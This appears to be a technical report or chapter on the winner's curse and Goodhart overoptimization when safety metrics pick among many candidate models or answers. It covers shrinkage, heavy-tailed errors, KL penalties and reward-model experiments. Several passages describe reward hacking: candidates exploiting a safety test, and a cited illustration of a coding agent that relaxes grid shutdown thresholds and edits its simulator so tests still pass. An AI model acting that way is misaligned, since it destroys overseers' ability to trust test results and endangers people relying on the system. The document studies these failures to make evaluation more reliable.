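Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated candidates that all had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and answered the same 500 questions. The best score overstated true accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with 3 candidates, 2.3 with 5, 3.1 with 10, 3.7 with 20 and 4.0 with 50.

Multiplying the standard error of one such score, 2.2 points, by c(n) predicts too large a gap, for instance 4.9 points with 50 candidates, because the candidates are scored on the same questions and an easy set raises all the scores together. In the simulation, the choice of questions accounts for about 23% of the variance. The other 77% corresponds to an SD of 1.9 points, which gives predicted gaps of 1.6, 2.2, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.3 points, close to what Xu and colleagues found.

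If the scores of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the winner's expected score is σ√(1 − ρ) × c(n). The *effective n* is the number of independent candidates whose winner would have the same expected score. It is about 25 for 50 candidates with ρ = 0.23, and about 16 for 100 candidates with ρ = 0.5.

Testing all candidates on the same questions helps, because it removes noise from the comparison and leaves the real differences alone, but similarity between the methods themselves hurts. Suppose an agent finds one decent method and then tries 100 small variations on it, so that 90% of the variance in target and systematic error is common to all of them. The remaining variance, which decides the winner, is 0.4 for the target, 0.1 for systematic error and 5.25 for noise. On average, the best-scoring variation scores 6.0 points above the family's true average but is really only 0.4 points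 better. The winner among 100 unrelated methods would be 3.1 points better than their true average. Even picking the higher scorer of two unrelated methods would give a larger real improvement than picking the best of the 100 variations.

Picking the best score also distorts comparisons between teams that try different numbers of candidates. When Xu and colleagues let one system try 50 candidates and an equally good one try 3, the first got the higher best score in 94% of trials. When both tried 3, it did so in 48%.

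They then looked at real searches, in which two programs tried to find better prompts for 11 open models on exam questions in mathematics and law. Each search produced a shortlist of six or ten prompts. Depending on the subject and the program, the best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value. These figures exaggerate the curse because the reference is the accuracy of a rule that picks from the shortlist almost at random, rather than the true accuracy of the best prompt. Under that rule, a 5-point lead makes a prompt only about 5% more likely to be chosen. A better reference comes from picking the best prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, repeated over ten random splits. The best prompt's score on the full set was 0.7 to 0.9 points above this reference in all four combinations of subject and program. This is a modest curse, as expected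 with short lists and more than 1,100 questions.

### Candidates with unequal noise

The example gives every candidate the same amount of noise. In practice, some candidates get shorter tests or answer in a style that the judge grades erratically. A noisier score is more likely to be extreme, so the noisiest candidates tend to win.

Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates are tested on 400 questions and the other 50, just as good on average, on 100 questions. The noise in the second group has an SD of 4.6 points. A candidate from that group will win about 95% of the time, with an average score of 11.5 and a true improvement of about 1.9. Testing only the first group would have given a lower winning score, 7.2, but a larger true improvement, 2.8. Adding the second group therefore leads the team to select a less safe model, even though all errors are normally distributed.

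*Invidious Comparisons*, by Gu and Koenker, applies empirical Bayes methods, which use all the scores to judge each one, to the problem of picking the best from measurements of unequal precision. In the example, this means discounting each score according to its own noise before comparing candidates. A score from 400 questions keeps 39% of its value, and one from 100 questions keeps 4/26, or 15%. Ranking by the discounted scores restores the true improvement to about 2.8 points.

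### Shrinking the score

Discounting of this kind, or *shrinkage*, is the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed. They described it as "disciplined skepticism". The corrected estimate is

average improvement + (σ_T²/σ²) × (score − average improvement)

where the average is over all candidates. For a winner with a score of 8.0 among candidates that average zero, this gives 0.39 × 8.0 = 3.1, which is the true expected value. For the winner of a search over 1,000 it gives 0.39 × 10.4 = 4.0, again correct. The formula doesn't contain n. Once a team knows how much candidates really vary and how noisy the test is, a score of 8 means the same thing whether it came from the tenth candidate or the thousandth. The estimate is still uncertain, with an SD of 1.6 points, so the true improvement behind a score of 8.0 could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 6.2.

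When all candidates' scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, so the team deploys the same model but reports a more accurate estimate of its safety.

The main difficulty is that nobody observes σ_T directly. A team can calculate the noise variance and subtract it from the variance of the scores, which in the example leaves 10.25 − 5.25 = 5. That is the combined variance of the target and the systematic error, and separating them takes a different test. Shrinking by 5/10.25 gives 3.9 points instead of 3.1, and the extra 0.8 is the winner's expected systematic error.

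The estimate also depends on the average effect of the candidates. If the typical candidate makes the model 2 points worse, a score of 8.0 shrinks to −2 + 0.39 × 10 = 1.9. When most changes do harm, a single candidate is enough to produce a winner's curse. A candidate that truly makes the model 2.3 points worse, which is one SD of the noise, will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the noise has added 3.5 points on average, so the team sees a gain of about 1.2.

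Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that harmful candidates are common. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, with four rewrites in each round. They then scored every rewrite on 600 separate questions to measure its real effect. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the setting.

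Their data also test shrinkage directly. They add to the model above an error that all rewrites in a round share, because each is compared with the same original. Across nine settings, they predicted what fraction of the winner's lead over the other rewrites would survive on separate questions. The normal model's predictions were off by 0.064 on average, and were too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrously bad. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead survived. When they estimated each run's shrinkage factor from its earlier rounds, the winners' estimated average lead was within 0.6 points of the true value, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. The estimate of the factor from a single run was quite imprecise, so this works better for averages than for any particular winner. The tasks measured accuracy, and safety scores may behave differently.

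### Tweedie's formula

Shrinkage by a constant factor assumes that the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution. A formula credited to the statistician Maurice Tweedie, which Robbins first reported in 1956, avoids that assumption and needs only normal noise of known variance v:

expected true value = s + v × (slope of ln p at s)

Here p(s) is the density of all observed scores, or how common scores near s are. Where higher scores are rarer, the slope of p is negative and the estimate is below s, because more candidates reached s through good luck from a lower true value than through bad luck from a higher one. The proof starts by averaging the normal noise curve over all possible true values, which gives p(s). Differentiating this gives p′(s) = p(s) × (expected true value − s)/v, which rearranges to the formula.

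In the example, ln p(s) is −s²/20.5 plus a constant, so its slope at 8.0 is −0.78. The estimate is therefore 8.0 − 5.25 × 0.78 = 3.9. Shrinking the score by a factor of 5/10.25 gives the same estimate, which includes the systematic error for the same reason.

Bradley Efron examined the formula as a correction for selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The formula has since become popular in genetics, where researchers scan the genome for variants linked to a disease and usually overestimate the strongest links. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a way to apply it that divides the range of scores into bins of equal width, estimates the density from the counts, and computes its slope. A genetic study may have hundreds of thousands of variants to estimate that density from. A search over 100 candidates has only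 about two scores more than 2 SDs above the mean, including the winner's, so any estimate of the slope at the winner's score is largely guesswork. For searches of that size, the constant factor is probably safer.

### Retesting the top few

Testing the winner on new questions requires no assumptions about distributions. In the example, the expected result is the target plus the systematic error, 3.9 points, with a standard error of 2.3 for 400 questions.

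Retesting several of the leaders also improves the choice. Suppose the team gives the ten best of its 100 candidates 1,600 new questions each, then picks the one with the best result over all 2,000. By an approximate calculation, the chosen candidate's true improvement rises from 3.1 points to about 4.0. Testing all 100 candidates on 1,600 questions would give about the same improvement but require 160,000 answers instead of 56,000. The winning score is still the highest of ten, so on average it overstates the true improvement, though by less than before. An unbiased figure for a safety report requires testing the winner on another set of questions that played no part in either choice.

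Xu and colleagues propose a method, SIREN, that needs only one pool of new questions. It repeatedly splits the pool in two, uses one half to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other half to score them, and averages the results. In their simulation, its estimate stayed within 0.3 points of the true value for every number of candidates. SIREN can be used only after the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed. It estimates the performance of the weighted mixture, which can differ from that of the single best candidate.

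A small retest can help a lot when the original test was tiny. Hu and Tang's loops chose rewrites using 16 questions, and the typical error in a loop's reported gain was 15.5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions took a tenth as many answers as the search. This retest removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points, which was still about as large as a typical gain.

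## When the metric's errors are extreme

The tables in the last section assume normal errors, under which a longer search finds a safer winner on average. But if a few candidates have errors far larger than the rest, a longer search is also more likely to find one of them, and beyond some n the winner becomes less safe.

### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the part that holds its largest values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, by which an error X is *heavy-tailed* if

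e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Otherwise they are *light-tailed*. The normal and exponential distributions have light tails. The log-normal distribution, Student's t distribution and power laws, in which the chance of exceeding x falls like 1/x^a, have heavy tails. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity.

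Error distributions with the same SD can have very different tails. A normal error exceeds 5 SDs about once in 3.5 million draws. An error that follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom exceeds 5 SDs about once in 620 draws and 10 SDs about once in 4,800.

The measurement noise on a 400-question test is light-tailed because the score averages many small, independent contributions. An extreme error has to come from something that affects many questions at once, such as a bug in the scoring code or a model habit that the judge always misreads, and is therefore usually systematic.

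### What a very high score reveals

Suppose a candidate scores 10 and its target value is either 0 or 1, so the error is either 10 or 9. The strength of the evidence the score gives for 1 over 0 depends on how much more common an error of 9 is than an error of 10.

| Error | 9 versus 10 | 99 versus 100 | Winner's target as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD 1 | 13,000 times as common | about 10⁴³ times | rises towards its maximum |
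| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | levels off |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | 1.5 times | 1.04 times | rises, then returns to the average |

With normal errors, an enormous score is almost impossible without a high target value. With power-law errors, a score of 100 is nearly as likely when the target is 0 as when it is 1, so it gives almost no information about the target. The last column comes from Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026). *Whether or Where?* proves the result for targets with an upper limit and errors independent of the target.

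Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for targets without an upper limit. They look at all candidates whose score exceeds a threshold and let the threshold rise. This is close to best-of-n selection, because the winner is a random draw from the candidates that score higher than the runner-up, and the runner-up's score rises with n. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The error is independent of the target.
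- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very large value about twice as often as one error does.
- The target's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, where t is the threshold.

The average target value of candidates above the threshold then falls back to the average over all candidates, so a long enough search does no better than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues call this result *catastrophic Goodhart*.

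The proof sorts the high scorers by target value. Most have an ordinary target value and get nearly all of their score from error. The error's tail is so flat at such high scores that a slightly larger error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so ordinary target values keep the proportions they had before selection. The remaining cases contribute almost nothing, because a very high target value is much rarer than a very large error, moderately large values of both are rarer than one extreme error, and a very low target value is rare to begin with.

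If the error's tail instead falls so steeply that errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t as t grows, and the target has no upper limit, the average target value above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Normally distributed errors have such a tail.

The amount of selection needed to cause harm varies widely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error. They estimate that selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction falls below roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. For a correlation of 0.99 this is 14%, or picking the best of about seven candidates. Picking the best of 100 without crossing this threshold would require a correlation of 0.99995. In one of their other examples, where the goal also follows a power law but with a thinner tail than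 the error's, the decline begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million.

Gui and colleagues simulated searches with n up to 512, at six levels of correlation between score and target. When the error followed Student's t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, the target always peaked and then fell within that range. With 30 degrees of freedom, which gives a heavy but much thinner tail, the target was still rising at 512. A heavy tail may therefore cause no decline in the target at any n that a team can practically run.

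### Errors that depend on the target

*Catastrophic Goodhart* grew out of a 2023 forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. In the post's comments, its writers explain that they deliberately assumed the metric's errors were independent of the target. Earlier work had already shown that pursuing a flawed goal can do harm when it takes resources away from the real one, and they wanted to show that selection can fail even without such a conflict. Real errors probably depend on the target, in which case selection can fail even if the errors have light tails.

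In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is normally distributed with an SD of 1. Candidates with a target value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed error with an SD of 2, and all others have no error. A score of 6 could come from a candidate whose target value is 6, but only about one in a billion is that good. A candidate with a target value near 0 needs an error of about 3 SDs to score 6, which is far more common. As the score rises, the average target value of the candidates that reach it tends to zero.

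Selecting on the metric can be worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal but its spread is largest for the worst candidates, a long enough search ends with the worst ones, because a larger spread matters more at extreme scores than a higher target value does. In a simulated case of this kind, the winner's target value fell 1.94 SDs from its peak and ended below average. The usual check on a metric may miss the problem, since in one of the failing cases the score still put 83% of random pairs in the right order.

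El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct the most extreme case, in which the metric's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Stricter selection on the metric then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity.

In a search for less sycophantic models, the worst candidates could have the most variable scores. A training method that damages a model might make its answers erratic, and the judge might sometimes score those answers as firm.

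### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train a language model to score well on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of

ln(probability under the new model/probability under the original model)

The distance between a new model and the original is measured in nats. If the new model produces only half of the original's outputs, by probability, and keeps their relative frequencies, the distance is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Keeping this distance small is meant to keep the new model's outputs among those the reward model scores accurately.

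Kwa and colleagues prove that this works if the target and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit. As β shrinks towards zero, the average target value of the best policy (the model that maximizes reward minus penalty) grows without limit. If a model's outputs had the same distribution of scores and target values as the candidates in the sycophancy example, the best policy would raise the average score by 10.25/β points and the average target value by 4/β. Lowering β from 4 to 1 would increase the gain in the target from 1 point to 4, and the KL divergence from 0.3 nats to 5.1.

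With a heavy-tailed error, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at almost no KL cost. To build one, choose a high threshold t and make outputs with rewards above t more likely until they form a share c/t of all outputs. Each earns at least t, so the average reward rises by at least about c. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × (−ln P(X > t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, −ln P(X > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at least c.

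Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which gives the original model an average reward of 1.5. Raising the share of outputs with rewards above 1,000 to 1% raises the average to about 16.5, and the new model's KL divergence from the original is 0.15 nats. Raising the share with rewards above a million to one in 100,000 gives the same average with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normal with an SD of 1, raising the share above 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

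The target's average barely changes because the target is light-tailed and the KL divergence is tiny. Aouad and colleagues prove that a KL divergence of at most K nats can raise the average of a normal target with SD σ by at most σ√(2K). At 0.0003 nats, the increase is at most about 0.02 SDs.

The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and ordinary training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would grow together, in which case the target could still improve. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the KL divergence. Once the average reward is large, making a model's rare exploits more extreme adds almost no KL divergence, and lowering the quality of its other answers leaves more room under the cap for this. How well KL penalties work in real training is an empirical question.

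A KL penalty is weak here because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it increases little when a tiny share of outputs becomes vastly more common. The χ² divergence uses the ratio itself. In the power-law example, it is about 100,000 for the first new model and 100 million for the second, so a χ² penalty would rule out both. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers judged KL penalties too weak and proposed χ² penalties instead.

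### Safeguards in a search over methods

A team running an automated search over training methods can apply versions of these penalties by rejecting candidates that have lost general ability, limiting how far each candidate may depart from the original model, or capping n.

A capability check has the same blind spot as a KL penalty, because it averages over many ordinary questions and a candidate that exploits the safety test may answer all of those normally. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a similar arrangement for single answers, in which a learned safety filter rejects some answers and the highest-scoring survivor wins. If a share ε of all answers is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer, the chance that an unsafe answer wins is at least

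1 − (1 − ε)^n

If each experiment independently has a probability ε = 1% of an extreme error, the chance of at least one such error among n experiments is 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. The filter can still look very accurate because its average error shrinks with ε. In tests with language models, unsafe experiments won more often as n grew because those that passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one that passed.

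Wachi and colleagues also prove what a limit on change can achieve. If a share κ of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe, and the selection rule stays within a χ² divergence D of picking among them at random, the unsafe share of winners is at most

κ + √(D × κ(1 − κ))

For κ = 0.1% and D = 1, this is 3.3%, whatever the value of n. The limit keeps the unsafe share from growing much, but it doesn't remove unsafe answers that have already passed, and it also restricts real gains. Similarly, in a search over methods, limiting each candidate to a short training run leaves less room for both harmful and useful changes.

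Best-of-n selection can make any type of candidate at most n times as common among winners as among candidates in general, so a cap on n limits this increase for every type, which a KL limit does not do. If one candidate in 10,000 has a flaw, candidates with that flaw can win at most 1% of searches over 100 candidates, however high they score. To choose the cap, though, a team has to guess how rare the flaws are.

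### One flawed candidate in a thousand

Suppose that each candidate in the sycophancy example has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that produces a perfect score whatever the model really does. One such flaw would be an answering style that the judge always scores as firm. Similarly, Bounite and Iklassov's crashed model server earned the best possible security score. The untrained model caves 30% of the time, so a perfect score is a 30-point improvement. Without the flaw, the test measures the target exactly. The flaw is unrelated to the target, and ties are broken at random.

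The chance that at least one of n candidates has the flaw is 1 − 0.999^n. If any candidate has it, a flawed candidate wins, and its expected true improvement is zero. If none has it, the best candidate wins, and its expected true improvement is 2 × c(n) points, where 2 points is the SD of true improvement and c(n) is the expected maximum from the last section. The winner's expected true improvement is therefore 0.999^n × 2 × c(n) points.

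| n | Chance that a flawed candidate wins | Winner's score | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 7.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 150 | 14% | 8.7 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21.4 | 2.4 | 19.0 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 28.9 | 0.4 | 28.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

The target peaks at about 4.6 points, or 2.3 SDs, for n between 100 and 150. A search over 1,000 candidates does worse on average than a search over ten. This overoptimization can happen without noise or an unlimited score.

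A perfect score would at least prompt someone to inspect the model. A flaw that adds 8 points would be harder to notice, because the best of 100 experiments scores roughly 8 points in the version of the example with ordinary noise.

Small searches often miss a metric's rare, extreme errors. If one candidate in 1,000 is flawed, a search over 100 contains no flawed candidate 90% of the time, and its results then look exactly like those of a flawless test. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if two metrics behave identically except in the top share δ of scores, the expected target value of the winner among n candidates differs between them by at most n × δ times the target's full range. The difference therefore stays small until n approaches 1/δ, so a successful pilot with 100 candidates is little evidence that a search over 1,000 will succeed.

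### Scores with an upper limit

Safety scores run from 0% to 100%, and a distribution with an upper limit cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. They also say that a bounded reward would prevent the failure they describe under a KL penalty. If the highest possible reward is 1, a few outputs can't raise a policy's average reward by much, and changing many outputs increases the KL penalty.

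In the flawed-candidate example, a selection rule that stays within 0.1 nats of a random pick would choose a flawed candidate less than 4% of the time. But by Aouad and colleagues' bound, the same limit would cap the gain in the target at 0.45 SDs, or 0.9 points, even with a flawless test.

Best-of-n selection has no such protection, because it depends only on how the candidates rank. Gui and colleagues point out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the winner unchanged. If a team compressed a score with a power-law error into a range from 0 to 100 this way, it would still deploy the same model.

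The gap between score and actual safety can have a heavy tail even when the score does not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that if a goal can take extremely bad values while the test score stays in a narrow range, the large positive errors are the goal's worst values. For example, a model could score 95% on a sycophancy test and then encourage a user's dangerous delusion. The test's scores have a small range, but the error could be very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this argument speculative because the error and the goal would then depend on each other, and their theorems would not apply.

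*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) limits even the true value of an outcome to between −1 and 1. It models a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for what its designer wants. In one illustration, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and receives rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. The agent relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A random or inactive agent would have left the grid roughly as it was.

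Their main theorem shows that avoiding such outcomes requires the proxy to contain a minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes. That minimum is inversely proportional to the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and in a complex world that chance is tiny. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, except perhaps similar ones. Real preferences have more structure, so the minimum is probably higher than ordinary systems need.

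Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy that carries very little information can beat the do-nothing baseline if a KL penalty of the right strength limits the agent. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The theorem establishes that a suitable proxy and penalty strength exist, but not how to find them.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" differently for bounded scores, to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. In their model, the chance that an answer scores within u of a maximum of 1 is u^(1/κ). With κ = 2, 10% of answers fall within 0.01 of the maximum, and with κ = 0.5 only one in 10,000 does. They estimate κ separately for each prompt and recommend plain best-of-n selection when it is small and more cautious selection when it is large. Their method needs no information about the target, which is both an advantage and a weakness. Gui and colleagues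 found that the spread of the top scores alone predicted where a long search would do harm no better than chance, although they did not test Hsu and colleagues' method.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards given by two open reward models. The first, built on Pythia 1.4B, scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The second, Starling 7B, scored similar random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The Pythia model's rewards looked approximately normal, as did Starling's rewards for the written texts. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens were also approximately normal.

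Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for texts that Starling would score highly. The best one earned a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using it for 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, far less reward for that divergence than the heavy-tailed theorem allows. They conclude that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed errors, but acknowledge that they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

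Aouad and colleagues provide indirect evidence in the same direction. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, whose scores served as the target. A formula based on choosing among independent normal variables explained 97% to 99% of the variation in how much the target improved. Heavy-tailed errors should have produced a worse fit. But each prompt had only 600 answers, so a flaw that occurs in one answer in 10,000 would have appeared for only about 6% of prompts.

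Gui and colleagues looked for harmful tails by checking whether the highest-scoring answers were correct. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was more accurate than the average answer. The other six were all in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when picking the highest-scoring of two answers and was 5.9 points lower when picking from 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, picking the highest-scoring answer was worse than picking at random, even with only two to choose from.

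Small changes in how a model scores answers can also matter. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the Tulu reward model worked well when it saw both the question and the answer. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped 6 points by n = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder did not reproduce the drop, so the cause may have been the change in prompt format rather than the missing question.

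Gui and colleagues then tried using the diagnosis to cap n. They used half of the data to find combinations with a bad tail and choose a cap, and the other half to test the cap. Compared with always picking the best of 32, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points on average over all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the tail measure at predicting where a cap would help.

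The method requires knowing which answers are correct. This can be checked for programs and mathematical solutions, but there is no such check for sycophancy or deception in real use. These studies also measured the tails of scores for single answers, while an automated search scores whole training methods, whose errors could have heavier or lighter tails.

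## What experiments with reward models measured

Theory shows that a longer search can end up choosing a less safe model. To find the number of candidates, n, at which this happens for a particular metric, researchers have to run the search and measure the target at each n. They have mostly done this with reward models, the learned scorers that developers use to pick the best of many answers. Producing and scoring one more answer takes little compute, so n can reach the tens of thousands, compared with about 150 training methods per problem in Anthropic's agent study.

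### A large model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that later work builds on. Measuring the quality of the chosen answers with human judges would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people and treated its preferences as correct. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. A language model then wrote many answers to each prompt, a proxy picked the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer. The gold score stands for actual safety, and the proxy's score stands for the safety metric.

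One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest of ten answers, and the gold model also scored it well. The proxy's best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, up from 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, down from 0.48. The proxy's best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

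The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model. They leave out any difference between the gold model and what people want, so they probably understate the gap in real use.

### How far selection moves a model

Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the search by the KL divergence between the answers it selects and the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-n, this follows from n alone. Rank all the answers a model might give by proxy score, and let u be the share of answers that rank below a given one. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over u, with density 1. The highest of n answers has density n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is therefore the winner's average value of ln(n × u^(n−1)), which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so

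KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds 2.3 nats. The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that no two scores tie. The result doesn't depend on the quality of the metric, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

### The fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gold score, measured from the original model's average. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

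best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that the proxy scores highly. Roughly, the constant α describes how fast the target improves at first, and β describes how fast that improvement wears off. Both constants differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy.

In the sycophancy example with normal errors, β is zero, and the winner's true improvement is about 1.7 points per unit of d whether n is 100 or 10,000. Gao and colleagues instead saw the gold score rise and then fall, which independent normal errors cannot produce. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

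Under the best-of-n law, the peak is at d = α/(2β). For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to n ≈ 150.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

This curve has a broad peak. Stopping at 10 candidates or continuing to 1,000 loses less than a fifth of the best possible gain, so a team whose results follow such a law doesn't need to know the ideal n precisely. The proxy score keeps rising as n grows, and the gap keeps widening.

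Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the search up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives a formula for the target's score but no equally good one for the proxy's. A formula fitted to the proxy's score in small searches underestimated it in larger ones. The target formula therefore does not predict the gap, and a gap extrapolated from small searches would probably be too small.

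### Proxy size, data and model size

Optimizing against larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α fixed across sizes and vary only β.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times instead of once on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the prediction error on unseen comparisons only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Random guessing gives 0.693.

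The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. For both models, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence because only two sizes were tested, but it suggests that how much a search exploits a metric depends mainly on the metric.

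### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. In best-of-n the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

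KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because a model can change its wording in ways that add to the divergence but affect neither score. Best-of-n adds little of this unnecessary divergence. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) calculated that a variant with a random n comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for the same optimum, so the extra divergence that Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from real training missing it.

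Gao and colleagues also tested the penalty. At a given KL divergence, training with it reached a higher proxy score but the same gold score, so the gap was wider. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, as stopping early would. This failure is milder than the one heavy-tailed errors allow. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

Replacing the proxy during training should help more. Under the paper's law for reinforcement learning, dividing the training into k equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β × d × ln k to the final gold score. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances of the stages add up, and the paper did not test it.

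### How much data the metric rests on

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of training data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one that combines the two limits they had proved, one set by the KL divergence and one by the number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the achievable gain grows as

√(min(ln M, K))

The smaller of K and ln M limits the gain. While K is below ln M, a longer search can find better answers. Beyond that point, only more comparisons help, and searching further risks overoptimization. Since K is about ln n − 1 for best-of-n, the largest useful n grows roughly in proportion to M. The gain grows very slowly with M, as going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(ln M) by 29%.

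To test the law, they trained proxies of three sizes on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the gold score at the number of answers, n, that gave the best result.

| Formula for the peak gain | Variation explained, smallest proxy |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% |
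| ln M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

These fits rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √(ln M) fitted better, and the difference was statistically significant.

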